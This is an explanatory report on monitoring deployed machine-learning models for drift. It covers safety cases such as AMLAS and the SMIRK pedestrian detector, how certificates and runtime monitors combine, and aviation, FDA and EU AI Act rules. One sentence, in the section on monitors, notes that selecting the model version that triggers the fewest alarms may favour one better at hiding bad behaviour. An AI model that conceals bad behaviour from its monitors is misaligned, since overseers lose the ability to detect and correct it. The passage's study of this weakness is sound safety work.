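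Ordinary conformal martingales also raise alarms at harmless changes. Prinster and colleagues reduce these alarms by reweighting the earlier cases to match the new mix of inputs. They also run a second martingale on the inputs alone to help find the cause of an alarm. If only the martingale that uses labels raises an alarm, concept drift is the likely explanation.

With a permitted false-alarm probability of 1%, the method by Prinster and colleagues detected concept drift in medical-spending data after an average of 116 cases, compared with 537 for the method by Podkopaev and Ramdas. The averages were 190 and 603 cases on a second dataset, and 173 and 803 on a third. Prinster and colleagues later corrected their main theorem by adding an assumption about how the data may depend on their past order, but the correction does not affect these experiments.

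*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested a martingale as a way to detect shifts on four classifiers that detect unsafe text. The martingale raised false alarms in at most 1% of runs without a shift. At one setting, it detected every shift for classifiers built on encoders, which analyse text, but only 57–77% of shifts for those built on decoders, which generate text.

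### When a decline follows a long quiet period

The figure of 380 labels applies when the error rate is 4% from the first label. If the rate is 2% at first, the logarithm of the ratio falls by about 0.0063 per label. After 1,000 such labels, the ratio is typically near 1/570, and detecting a rise to 4% would then take about another 1,180 labels.

The CUSUM procedure solves this by resetting the ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1. It will eventually raise a false alarm, but a threshold of 10,000 guarantees an average of at least 10,000 labels before that happens. With that threshold, detecting a rise to 4% takes up to about 1,200 labels.

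Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, keep the limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm. They divide the starting stake among bets that begin at different times, so that some of it has not yet been bet when the change comes. In one test with 8,000 clean photographs followed by corrupted ones, their method needed a median of 51 corrupted images to raise an alarm, compared with 245 for an earlier martingale. They also prove that, with such a guarantee, the delay must grow at least with the logarithm of the time before the change.

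Their method computes a score from each input and needs no labels. It could detect a damaged camera quickly, but not the new microbe in the sepsis example.

### Labels that arrive a month late

Suppose a hospital confirms 20 diagnoses a day, each 30 days after the prediction. Collecting 380 labels takes 19 days, so the alarm comes about 49 days after the error rate doubles. By then, a model that handles 1,000 cases a day will have made about 980 more errors than it would have at the old rate.

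Ten times as many labels would shorten the collection to about two days but leave the 30-day wait, for a total of about 32 days. Diagnosing a small random sample sooner could therefore help more than collecting more late labels.

Sequential tests can process labels in delayed batches, but the team must still check whether the delay depends on the result. If patients with missed diagnoses return within days, while correct negative results take a month to confirm, the error rate estimated from the first labels will be too high.

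### Evidence from real use

Few studies have tested these methods in real operations. Of the 136 publications that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, only 18 (13%) included an industrial evaluation or research with practitioners. More than half relied on laboratory experiments, simulations or similar tests, and nearly a quarter proposed a method without a formal evaluation. Almost half of the publications described monitoring that needs no true labels, which is convenient but leaves concept drift hard to detect. Several methods also needed engineers to set alarm thresholds by hand or experts to label data, and treated the experts' labels as always correct.

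In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reached a similar conclusion from 44 studies, few of which followed a system through long-term use. They cite an analysis of 53,925 open-source projects in which developers adopted tools for recording experiments much more often than tools for detecting drift.

The most developed medical example in the review is Assess-AI, a registry from the American College of Radiology that monitors imaging models at several healthcare facilities. A language model extracts diagnoses from anonymized radiology reports, and the registry compares them with the imaging model's predictions. Hospital staff investigate disagreements. The extracted diagnoses serve as labels without a separate audit of every scan, but the language model can misread a report. A report can also repeat the imaging model's mistake if the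 radiologist relied on that model's output.

One industrial system for detecting phishing reportedly picked up drift within 18 seconds while handling 2,300 requests a second. Such speed is possible because statistics on inputs need no labels. The 18-second figure does not show how long operators would take to learn that the system was missing more attacks. With so few field studies, there is little basis for estimating how often deployed models decline or how much sooner monitoring ends the harm.

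### When a model changes its own labels

Using a model can change the outcomes later used to judge it. Suppose a sepsis program flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. If early antibiotics prevent half of those cases, the records show only 20 patients with sepsis. The program's positive predictive value appears to fall from 40% to 20% because the alerts led to treatment that prevented sepsis. A model retrained on these records could classify similar patients as low risk.

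The bias can also go the other way, as with the Epic model, where antibiotics ordered after an alert could help to confirm it.

A hospital could withhold alerts for a random group of patients to see what happens without the alerts, but Nirujan and colleagues note that ethical or legal rules may prevent this. The hospital could instead compare sites that introduce the program at different times, though the sites may differ in other ways.

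In other cases, a decision prevents anyone from seeing the outcome. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan, so its labels exclude the people its model rejected. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) developed a correction for such selective labels when the mix of inputs also changes. In tests on intensive-care records, it tracked the true error more closely than methods that handled only one of the two problems. But it assumes that the recorded data explain who received a label. If a doctor ordered a test because a patient looked unwell and nobody recorded that impression, the method would not correct for it.

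### Who acts on an alarm

A company with 50 models that tests 40 input measurements per model each day runs 2,000 tests a day. Even at a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would receive about 20 false alarms a day. Nirujan and colleagues report that repeated alarms with no clear consequence lead some teams to ignore or disable their monitors. An alarm based on errors measured on labelled data and a tolerance agreed beforehand is easier to take seriously, but it comes later.

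The right response to a decline depends on its cause. If a software update has changed the units of a blood test, engineers should repair the data feed, because retraining would teach the model to rely on the fault. If the patients themselves have changed, the model may need new training data. Nirujan and colleagues point out that separate tools often monitor the data, the model and the servers, which makes the cause hard to trace.

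Responsibility is often divided. The supplier may control the model, while the hospital controls its data and the doctors decide how to respond to each alert. Before release, they should agree on who investigates an alarm, how quickly, and who has the authority to restrict the model or switch it off. Whoever has that authority may have to act before anyone knows the cause, particularly if the next labels won't arrive for a month.

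## How do proofs, tests and monitoring add up to a deployment decision?

Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The developer of a machine-learning system can use a safety case to set out what certificates, tests and monitors each contribute, and which risks none of them covers.

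### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence, such as test results, establishes facts. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

A hypothetical hospital program marks X-rays as urgent or routine, and a monitor sends doubtful ones to a radiologist. The main claim is that the program is safe enough to use in that hospital. The table divides this claim into smaller ones.

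| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The program labels the hospital's X-rays accurately | Tests on recent X-rays from the hospital |
| Tiny changes to an X-ray do not alter its label | Robustness certificates |
| The monitor catches most wrong labels | Tests of the monitor on the program's errors |
| Radiologists read the rejected X-rays in time | A trial with the hospital's staff |

A certificate supports only the claim about tiny changes. Even for that claim, anyone arguing for deployment has to explain why changes of that size matter in this hospital and why the proof applies to the software that runs there. They must also show that the list of claims is complete, because all four could be true and the program could still be dangerous if nobody thought of X-rays filed under the wrong patient's name.

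### The AMLAS method

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method for writing the part of a safety case that deals with a machine-learning component. It has six stages:

1. Work out what the component has to do to keep the whole system safe.
2. Turn this into measurable requirements for the model, which must cover both performance and robustness.
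3. Collect separate data for development, internal testing and final verification.
4. Train the model and record the reasons for the main choices.
5. Verify every requirement by testing, formal proof or both, independently of the developers.
6. Install the model in the system, test it there, and monitor it in use.

The developers make a separate argument for each stage, and may have to return to an earlier stage if they find a problem. They repeat the last stage for every update.

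A robustness certificate serves as evidence for a robustness requirement in stage 5 of AMLAS. But AMLAS defines robustness broadly enough to cover conditions such as flooded roads and failing sensors. A developer who relies on a proof must therefore justify that the proved property is a good enough translation of the safety requirement, and that the mathematical model in the proof behaves like the trained model.

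Hawkins and colleagues warn that a proof for pixel changes below 0.06 is little help in predicting how well a network will work in rain. They consider such a result meaningful only if someone can translate the limit into terms that matter in use, such as steering angles. This is easier for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, whose inputs are the positions and movements of aircraft, than for a network whose input is an image.

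### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, used AMLAS to write a complete safety case for the pedestrian detector in SMIRK, an emergency braking system for a simulated car. When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, the detector, a neural network, checks the camera picture for a pedestrian. A second network, the monitor, tries to reconstruct the part of the picture that contains the object, and rejects the object as unfamiliar if the reconstruction is poor. The car brakes only if the detector finds a pedestrian and the monitor does not reject the object.

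The operating conditions were limited to country roads in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 kilometres per hour, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, AMLAS called for 34 items, such as requirements, datasets and test results. The team excluded deliberate attacks. It relied on tests because it considered them much more mature than proofs for this kind of network. The robustness requirements concerned the range of operating conditions and the pose, size and appearance of pedestrians, so a certificate for tiny pixel changes would not have satisfied any of them.

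The table shows how the monitor affected two requirements on the verification pictures.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians within 50 metres | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per picture within 80 metres | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

SMIRK could not meet the limit on false detections without the monitor, but the monitor also made missed pedestrians about 18 times as common. Rejecting a picture prevents the car from braking, so when the monitor wrongly rejects a picture of a pedestrian, the system misses that pedestrian. Once the monitor rejects an object, that object stays rejected in later pictures.

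The miss rate averaged 3.2% but differed greatly between pedestrians. The verification pictures showed three figures that had not appeared in training: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. The construction worker accounted for 2,546 of the 2,762 misses that the monitor added, all of them within 50 metres. Each figure appeared in about a third of the pictures, so SMIRK missed the construction worker in roughly 8% of his pictures at that range, above the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met every requirement, but they calculated separate rates only for children.

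In 25 simulated drives towards a pedestrian, SMIRK braked every time and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car, so even immediate detection came too late.

### A worked decision

Suppose the operating conditions for the hospital's X-ray program cover adult patients and the types of scanner that the developer tested.

| | Inside operating conditions | Outside operating conditions |
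|---|---|---|
| Share of X-rays | 95% | 5% |
| Program's error rate | at most 0.1% | 20% |
| Share of errors that the monitor misses | 10% | 20% |
| Undetected errors per million X-rays | at most 95 | 2,000 |

The last row comes from multiplying the three rates in each column:

0.95 × 0.001 × 0.10 = 0.000095 and 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.002.

The total is 2,095 undetected errors per million X-rays. A perfect certificate for every X-ray inside the operating conditions could remove at most 95 of them, or less than 5%. The actual number would be lower, because a certificate does not correct a label that was already wrong.

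Other improvements would reduce undetected errors much more. If the monitor missed 10% of the errors outside the operating conditions instead of 20%, there would be 1,000 fewer undetected errors. If the hospital used checks such as patient age and scanner type to send four-fifths of the X-rays outside those conditions straight to a radiologist, there would be 1,600 fewer.

The assumed monitor is better than some real ones. The three runway monitors that Dario and colleagues tested together missed about half of the network's errors. If the hospital's monitor also missed about half of the errors in both groups, there would be 5,475 undetected errors per million, and a certificate could still remove less than 9% of them. With the original figures, the two groups would contribute equal numbers of undetected errors only if about one X-ray in 400 fell outside the operating conditions.

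### When a certificate matters most

The result is different if a determined attacker can make only small changes. Suppose an insurer uses the same program to check claims, and fraudsters tamper with 1% of the X-rays, all within the operating conditions. The scanner adds a digital signature that protects the whole picture except the last bit of each brightness value, where other software writes a watermark. So the fraudsters can change each value by at most one step on a scale from 0 to 255.

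Suppose also that 90% of the fraudsters' attacks produce a wrong label, and that the monitor misses 90% of these because the fraudsters have practised on a copy of it. The attacks then cause 8,100 undetected errors per million X-rays (0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0081), compared with 2,094 from other causes. If every genuine X-ray had the correct label and a certificate for changes of up to 1/255, those attacks would all fail, which would remove about 79% of the undetected errors.

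Certifying only some X-rays protects the insurer much less when an attacker can choose which ones to alter. If the insurer could certify 65% of the X-rays, the fraudsters could concentrate on the rest. To stop them, the insurer would need a person to review every X-ray without a certificate.

A certified program may also make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. If its error rate inside the operating conditions rose by 8.6 percentage points, the additional undetected mistakes would cancel the whole benefit. A loss of that size is realistic, since on CIFAR-10 the certified network trained by Melis and colleagues was 9.5 points less accurate on unaltered images than its adversarially trained teacher.

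The insurer should first ask whether it can close the channel this attack uses. Signing the whole picture after the watermark is added would stop the attack without a robustness certificate.

### Why average rates cannot simply be multiplied

The hospital's calculation is correct because it uses the monitor's miss rate among the program's own errors, separately for each group. Using overall averages would give too low a figure. The program's average error rate is 1.095%, and the average of the two miss rates, weighted by the number of X-rays, is 10.5%. Multiplying these gives about 1,150 undetected errors per million X-rays, little more than half the true figure, because most errors occur in the group where the monitor also misses a larger share of them.

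Repeated checks also help less when they fail together, as a model and its monitor can. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that looks for pedestrians in several consecutive frames and takes the majority result. If the detector is right in 80% of frames and its errors are independent, a majority of five frames is right 94% of the time. But a van that hides the pedestrian in one frame may hide them in all five.

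A monitor that uses a model's internal values can fail when the model fails, so Dario and colleagues suggest first filtering out clearly unfamiliar inputs and using the monitor only on the rest.

Retraining can also change how well a monitor works. Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a car with a machine-learning controller and a separate safety monitor. They found that improving the controller could make the monitor less effective, even to the point of making the car less safe overall. For example, a controller might make 100 dangerous errors, of which the monitor misses 10. If training cuts the errors to 40 but the monitor misses 15 of these, undetected errors rise from 10 to 15. A developer should therefore retest the monitor after every change to the model.

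A developer can also weaken a monitor by using it to choose between models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that choosing the version that triggers the fewest alarms may favour one that is better at hiding bad behaviour.

Some engineers interviewed for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) objected to relying on the monitor alone for safety. One reason is that the developer must then show that a model not built to safety standards cannot interfere with the monitor.

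### Staged release, stopping rules and rollback

All the figures in the hospital's calculation are estimates. A staged release lets the hospital check them while limiting the harm if they are wrong. Hawkins and colleagues recommend testing a system in a controlled setting first, and give the example of a six-month hospital trial in which a program offers guidance but clinicians make every diagnosis. The hospital could plan its release like this:

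| Stage | Who sets the priority | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | Radiologists, who do not see the program's labels | Fewer than 30 undetected errors in 10,000 X-rays |
| Advice | Radiologists, who see the labels | No increase in treatment delays over three months |
| One clinic | The program, unless the monitor objects | Error rate in random audits stays within the limit for six months |
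| Whole hospital | The program, unless the monitor objects | Audits continue |

The estimate of 2,095 undetected errors per million implies about 21 undetected errors in 10,000 X-rays. A limit of 30 distinguishes this rate well from one twice as high. If errors are independent, the chance of reaching the limit is about 4% at the estimated rate and about 98% at double that rate.

The hospital should set these limits before it sees any results. Otherwise, the team could extend a disappointing trial until the figures happened to improve, or find reasons to exclude some errors. If the team wants to check the results continuously, it can use a sequential test. Severe failures need a separate rule, because an average can hide them. For example, the hospital might pause the release if the program marks even one collapsed lung as routine and nobody can explain why.

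To roll back to an earlier version, the hospital has to keep the old model together with its preprocessing, thresholds and monitor, since a new monitor may not work with an old model. Rolling back helps if an update caused the problem. If a new scanner caused it, the old version may fail too, and the hospital will need enough radiologists to read every X-ray. It will also need a record of the X-rays the faulty version handled, so doctors can recheck them.

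Software can enforce some of these rules. Nirujan and colleagues describe release pipelines that automatically block an update if it misses its safety thresholds or if nobody can verify where it came from. But in the studies they reviewed, few systems connected monitoring results to the people and procedures that could act on them.

### Updating the case from field data

A safety case can go out of date even if its owner changes nothing. Lee and colleagues note that many applications depend on a language model that another company owns and may update without warning. Using the system also produces evidence that the developer did not have before release.

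Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a way to add that evidence to the case. They divide the operating conditions into situations, such as rain at night, and keep a separate count of successes and failures for each. The estimated success rate is

(successes + 1)/(cases + 2).

The estimate starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which prevents extreme conclusions from very few cases. After a single failure, the estimated success rate is 33% instead of zero. If the system is only 80% sure that it is raining, a failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for rain and 0.2 to the failure count for dry weather.

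Herd and colleagues tried the method on a network that finds people in photographs taken from cars.

| Situation | People in the photographs | Found | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0% |

The overall figure does not show the problem in fog. The sample of 22 people is small, but if the cases are independent, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate in fog still runs only from about 8% to 45%. Herd and colleagues conclude that the developer should either restrict use in such conditions or first collect more data in them.

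The photographs came from a stored collection, so the experiment did not test the method on a system in use. The method also gives old data as much weight as new data, so a long good record can hide a recent decline. Combining many conditions leaves too few cases in each situation. For example, ten conditions with three values each would give 59,049 situations. The method also cannot account for attacks or other events missing from the list of situations.

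### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The people who write a safety case usually want to release the system, so they may look for evidence that it is safe and overlook evidence that it isn't.

The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, which found that the aircraft's safety case "missed the key dangers" and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". The paper adds that Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases, identified similar problems, including confirmation bias. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it may be impossible to write a safety case without this bias.

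Some safety engineers doubt that safety cases are any worse than other methods. In a 2014 mailing-list post, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Peter Ladkin asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft did not suffer from the same bias. A later post, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reports that some companies submit the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems, and that its author saw no systematic bias. These personal observations don't rule out bias in both systems.

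Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, two of whom helped write AMLAS, accept the risk of confirmation bias as a credible criticism of safety cases. They reject other criticisms, such as the claim that developers write safety cases only at the end of a project.

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any proposed method of calculating confidence in a safety case gives trustworthy results. Researchers who propose these methods usually support them with an example that gives a plausible answer instead of a controlled test.

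A more promising reply is to have people look for defeaters, facts or objections that undermine part of the argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends a debate in which the developers make their strongest argument and others look for its weaknesses. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) lists the weak argument that a drone is safe because its last 100 flights were uneventful. By the 3/n rule, those flights support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 3%.

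SMIRK's failures to detect the construction worker are a defeater for the claim that the system detects pedestrians whatever their appearance. A separate team had verified the detector, but against a requirement that averaged over all pedestrians. Critics can find the problem because Borg and colleagues published results for each group.

Someone also has to record each objection and follow it up. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for this. In two case studies from different fields, the forms exposed hidden assumptions and gaps in the reasoning, but the studies did not test whether using the forms makes systems safer.

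## What do regulators and developers require in practice?

Rules for aviation, medical devices and general-purpose AI rely mainly on testing before release and monitoring afterwards. None of the main rules in these fields requires a robustness certificate. The European aviation regulator, EASA, comes closest by treating mathematical proof as a promising way to meet some of its objectives.

| | Aviation (EASA) | Medical devices (US FDA) | General-purpose AI (US states and company frameworks) |
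|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Evidence for each objective, from the data to the installed model | Evidence of safety and effectiveness, often by comparison with a device already on sale | A published safety framework and the company's own tests |
| Formal proof | Encouraged for some objectives | Not required | Not required |
| Monitoring | Inputs, outputs and confidence in use, and trends over time | Deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions | Serious safety incidents |
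| After an update | Repeat the affected objectives | New submission for a significant change, unless an approved plan covers it | New public report for a new or substantially modified model |

### What EASA wants to see before approval

EASA set out its approach in a March 2024 concept paper, which covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. A company applying for approval has to meet objectives covering the data, the training, the trained model and the software installed in the aircraft. EASA calls this learning assurance.

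Aviation needs new objectives because some of the usual software checks reveal little about a neural network. Testers of conventional software measure how much of the code their tests have run. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a talk from the aircraft-equipment maker Collins Aerospace, points out that 100% coverage is too easy to reach for a neural network. The network runs nearly the same code for every input, so one test can cover almost all of it without revealing unwanted behaviour.

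One of the objectives asks for a limit on the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error rate in development and its error rate in use. EASA gives a classical formula for this limit,

√((d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n),

where n is the number of training examples, δ is the permitted chance that the limit is wrong, and d measures how complex the family of models is. For d = 1 million, bringing the limit down to one percentage point would take more than 120 billion training examples. EASA accepts that such limits are often too loose for neural networks, and allows applicants to use a large separate test set instead. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 15,000 independent test images are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the true error rate is at most one percentage point above the measured one. Like certified accuracy, this figure is an average, and it assumes that the test images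 resemble those in use.

The test set also has to cover every pair of operating conditions, such as rain at night. Ten conditions with three possible values each give 405 pairs of values and 59,049 full combinations. Testing every pair is feasible, but it can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are present at once.

### Stability and robustness

EASA distinguishes between stability and robustness, though researchers often use one name for both. A model is stable if ordinary fluctuations, such as sensor noise, do not upset its output. It is robust if it copes with adverse conditions, including snow, fog, inputs outside the operating conditions and adversarial examples.

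A robustness certificate fits the stability objective best, but the size of the change has to be representative of the operating conditions, so a developer cannot choose 2/255 just because researchers use it. Suppose a camera adds random noise to each brightness value, with a standard deviation of one step on the scale of 255. About 4.6% of the values, or nearly 7,000 in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, will then move by more than two steps. An ℓ∞ certificate of 2/255 would therefore cover practically none of the noisy pictures. A limit of six steps would cover nearly all of them, but certified accuracy at that distance is much lower.

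For robustness, EASA asks for test cases. It describes formal methods (mathematical proof techniques) as promising but so far "limited to local evaluations". It also suggests using these methods to search for adversarial examples, which the developer can add to the training data.

EASA has firmer expectations for the step after training, when the developer converts the model to run on the aircraft's computer. The applicant has to list the properties that should survive the conversion and verify that they do. EASA expects this to require specific verification methods and gives formal methods as an example. This addresses false certificates caused by rounding or quantisation. Elsewhere in the paper, however, EASA mentions running the same test set before and after conversion and comparing the results, which would not reveal changes in the model's behaviour on inputs outside the test set.

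### What the Collins study could prove

In a joint study called ForMuLA, published in April 2023, EASA and Collins tried formal methods on a real product, a neural network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the study used proofs and statistical methods to check the quality of the data and the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour.

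Part of the intended behaviour was monotonicity, meaning that the output moves in only one direction as an input rises. If a measurement that indicates wear goes up and everything else stays the same, the estimated remaining life should not go up as well. Write f(x) for the estimate from measurements x. If x′ shows more wear than x, the verifier has to prove that

f(x′) ≤ f(x).

This is more useful to a maintenance engineer than a proof that the output stays the same, because the estimate should change as a bearing wears out. It is possible because each input, unlike a single pixel, has a physical meaning.

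The same kind of property is hard to prove for every possible input. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (2023) reduces properties of the whole network to a representative set that existing verifiers could handle. Verifying this set gives strong evidence about the cases it includes, but extending that evidence to all bearings is an engineering judgement.

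EASA concluded from ForMuLA that verification tools needed further development before they could handle networks with many inputs. For applications where a failure would have only minor effects, Cofer proposed ordinary testing with some information about the data and the network. He thought small networks with a few well-defined sensor inputs, such as ACAS Xu, might be used even for critical functions, because developers could rule out unwanted behaviour by proof or very dense testing. In his view, complex networks, such as those that interpret images, could not yet meet the objectives. Verifiers have improved since 2023, but their proofs for image networks still cover only inputs close to individual images.

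Proofs can also find faults in small networks. Cofer reports an analysis of a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. The verifier showed that the aircraft always turns away from another aircraft flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but that it failed to turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. A finite set of simulated flights might have missed that case.

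### Monitoring an approved aircraft system

EASA wants the system itself to check, while it runs, that its inputs stay within the operating conditions, its outputs stay within the expected performance, and its confidence is high enough. The input check has to cover the range of each input and the distribution of inputs. The developer therefore needs a runtime monitor and drift monitoring.

The applicant must also define measures, target values, alarm thresholds and evaluation periods before the system enters service. EASA leaves the numbers to the applicant. This is sensible because the systems differ so much, but it means a monitor could formally meet the objective while rejecting many correct outputs, as the three runway monitors did.

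The system has to record enough data for the airline to check that the system is used safely, for the developer to look for a gradual decline, and for accident investigators to reconstruct what happened. For an aircraft, the investigators' copy must be stored in memory that can survive a crash.

Machine-learning systems also need to be monitored for security. EASA warns that their initial protection may weaken faster than that of ordinary aviation technology, because no defence has proved effective in all cases. The system should therefore be able to fail safely under an unforeseen attack.

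### What an update triggers in aviation

EASA does not currently accept models that continue to learn while in use. For other changes, which objectives apply again depends on what changed.

| Change | Example | Main work that applies again |
|---|---|---|
| Place of use | Approval for another airport | Data and checks on the trained model |
| Task | A detector of aircraft also has to find drones | Nearly everything |
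| Training software | A newer version of the software library | Training, checks on the model, conversion and installation |
| Computer on board | A different processor | Conversion and installation |

The monitoring objectives apply after every one of these changes. The last row matters most for certificates, because a new processor can change how the network rounds its results. EASA says differences between mathematical libraries should be analysed. It also notes that guidance is still needed for graphics processors, which run many neural networks.

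### Aviation rules in December 2026

Much of this is still guidance or a proposal. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to each area of aviation. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was still moving towards such requirements by September 2026.

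In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a draft of its next concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds systems that operate with little or no human involvement and models trained by trial and error. EASA can draw on MLEAP, a research project in which it and its partners assessed methods for checking data, generalisation and robustness on complex aviation examples.

The industry standard is late as well. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write engineering standards, formed a joint committee in 2019 to write one for machine learning in aircraft and ground equipment. They opened a draft for comment in August 2025, as EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a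 draft and now gives 31 December 2026. The standard's examples and supporting information are due in June 2027. Until then, applicants have to agree much of the detail with the regulator case by case.

EASA (2026) has suggested questions that other aviation authorities can ask applicants, including how a company will detect declining performance, data drift and unexpected behaviour after release. EASA also wants the amount of evidence to depend on how much people rely on the output. A software tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently checks its output.

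### The FDA's plans for future changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most moderate- and high-risk medical devices before they are sold, including software that counts as a device. A manufacturer normally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This requirement is awkward for machine learning because retraining can improve a model but also introduce new errors.

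A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review future changes in advance. The agency's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, first issued in final form in December 2024, recommends three parts:

1. A description of the planned changes.
2. A protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change.
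3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they affect one another.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes the plan describes without another submission, provided it follows the protocol. The authorisation does not cover changes that fail the tests or that the plan does not describe.

Suppose the manufacturer of the hospital's X-ray program plans to retrain it for a new scanner. The protocol might require 95% confidence that the new version finds at least 90% of urgent cases. If it finds 465 of 500 urgent cases (93%) in a new test set, the lower confidence limit is about 91% and the update passes. If it finds 93 of 100, the rate is the same but the lower limit is about 89%, so the update fails. The manufacturer has to set the test size and pass mark before seeing the results.

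The plan could also require a verifier to recertify the new weights, but the FDA does not ask for this. The FDA's approach leaves more room for learning during use than EASA's, because a plan can include updates that the software makes automatically. Such updates need particularly good tests, since an engineer might not look at a new version before patients depend on it.

### Measuring medical devices in use

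US medical device manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to. They must also report malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Reports are usually due within 30 days after the manufacturer learns of the event.

These reports work better for a broken pump than for a model that has slowly become less accurate, because that decline is visible only when someone counts errors across many patients with confirmed diagnoses.

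The FDA has started to address this gap. Its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, encouraged manufacturers to describe how they would monitor performance after release. In September 2025 the agency published a request for comment, *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World*, asking manufacturers, hospitals and others which measures and data they use, what prompts them to investigate, and how they respond when performance declines. The request created no new duty, but it indicates that the FDA was still looking for workable methods several years after hospitals had widely adopted prediction models.

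### Articles 15 and 72 of the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety parts of certain products. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, has to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup or fail-safe plans.

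Article 15 also mentions adversarial examples directly. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to them and to other attacks, such as tampering with training data. A robustness certificate could be evidence of prevention, but so could adversarial training backed by attack tests. The Act sets no norm, radius or minimum certified accuracy.

Article 72 requires the provider to have a plan for monitoring the system after release. The provider must actively collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Waiting for complaints would not be enough. Checking only that the servers are working would not be enough either, because processor and memory use can look normal while a model's accuracy falls, as Nirujan and colleagues note. But the provider often depends on the organisations using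 the system to tell it what the correct outputs were, so it may find out about errors late or never.

If a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system, it must reassess whether the system meets the requirements. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. A developer could therefore use much the same change plan for both the FDA and the European rules.

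Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, the rules for the high-risk uses it lists, such as hiring, apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products already subject to EU safety law apply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Developers should check the dates in the current Article 113 before planning a release.

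Article 108 of the EU AI Act requires the EU to take the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, into account when it writes aviation rules. EASA's proposed specifications are meant to do this, so a maker of landing guidance will meet Article 15 mainly through EASA. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under Article 55, which has applied since August 2025 and requires them to carry out adversarial testing and report serious incidents.

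### Release frameworks for general-purpose AI

The developers of leading language models publish frameworks that describe when they will release a model. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a typical example, requires the company to test whether a model has reached a stated level of dangerous ability, for instance in biology or cybersecurity. If it has, the company must put safeguards in place and judge them sufficient before release.

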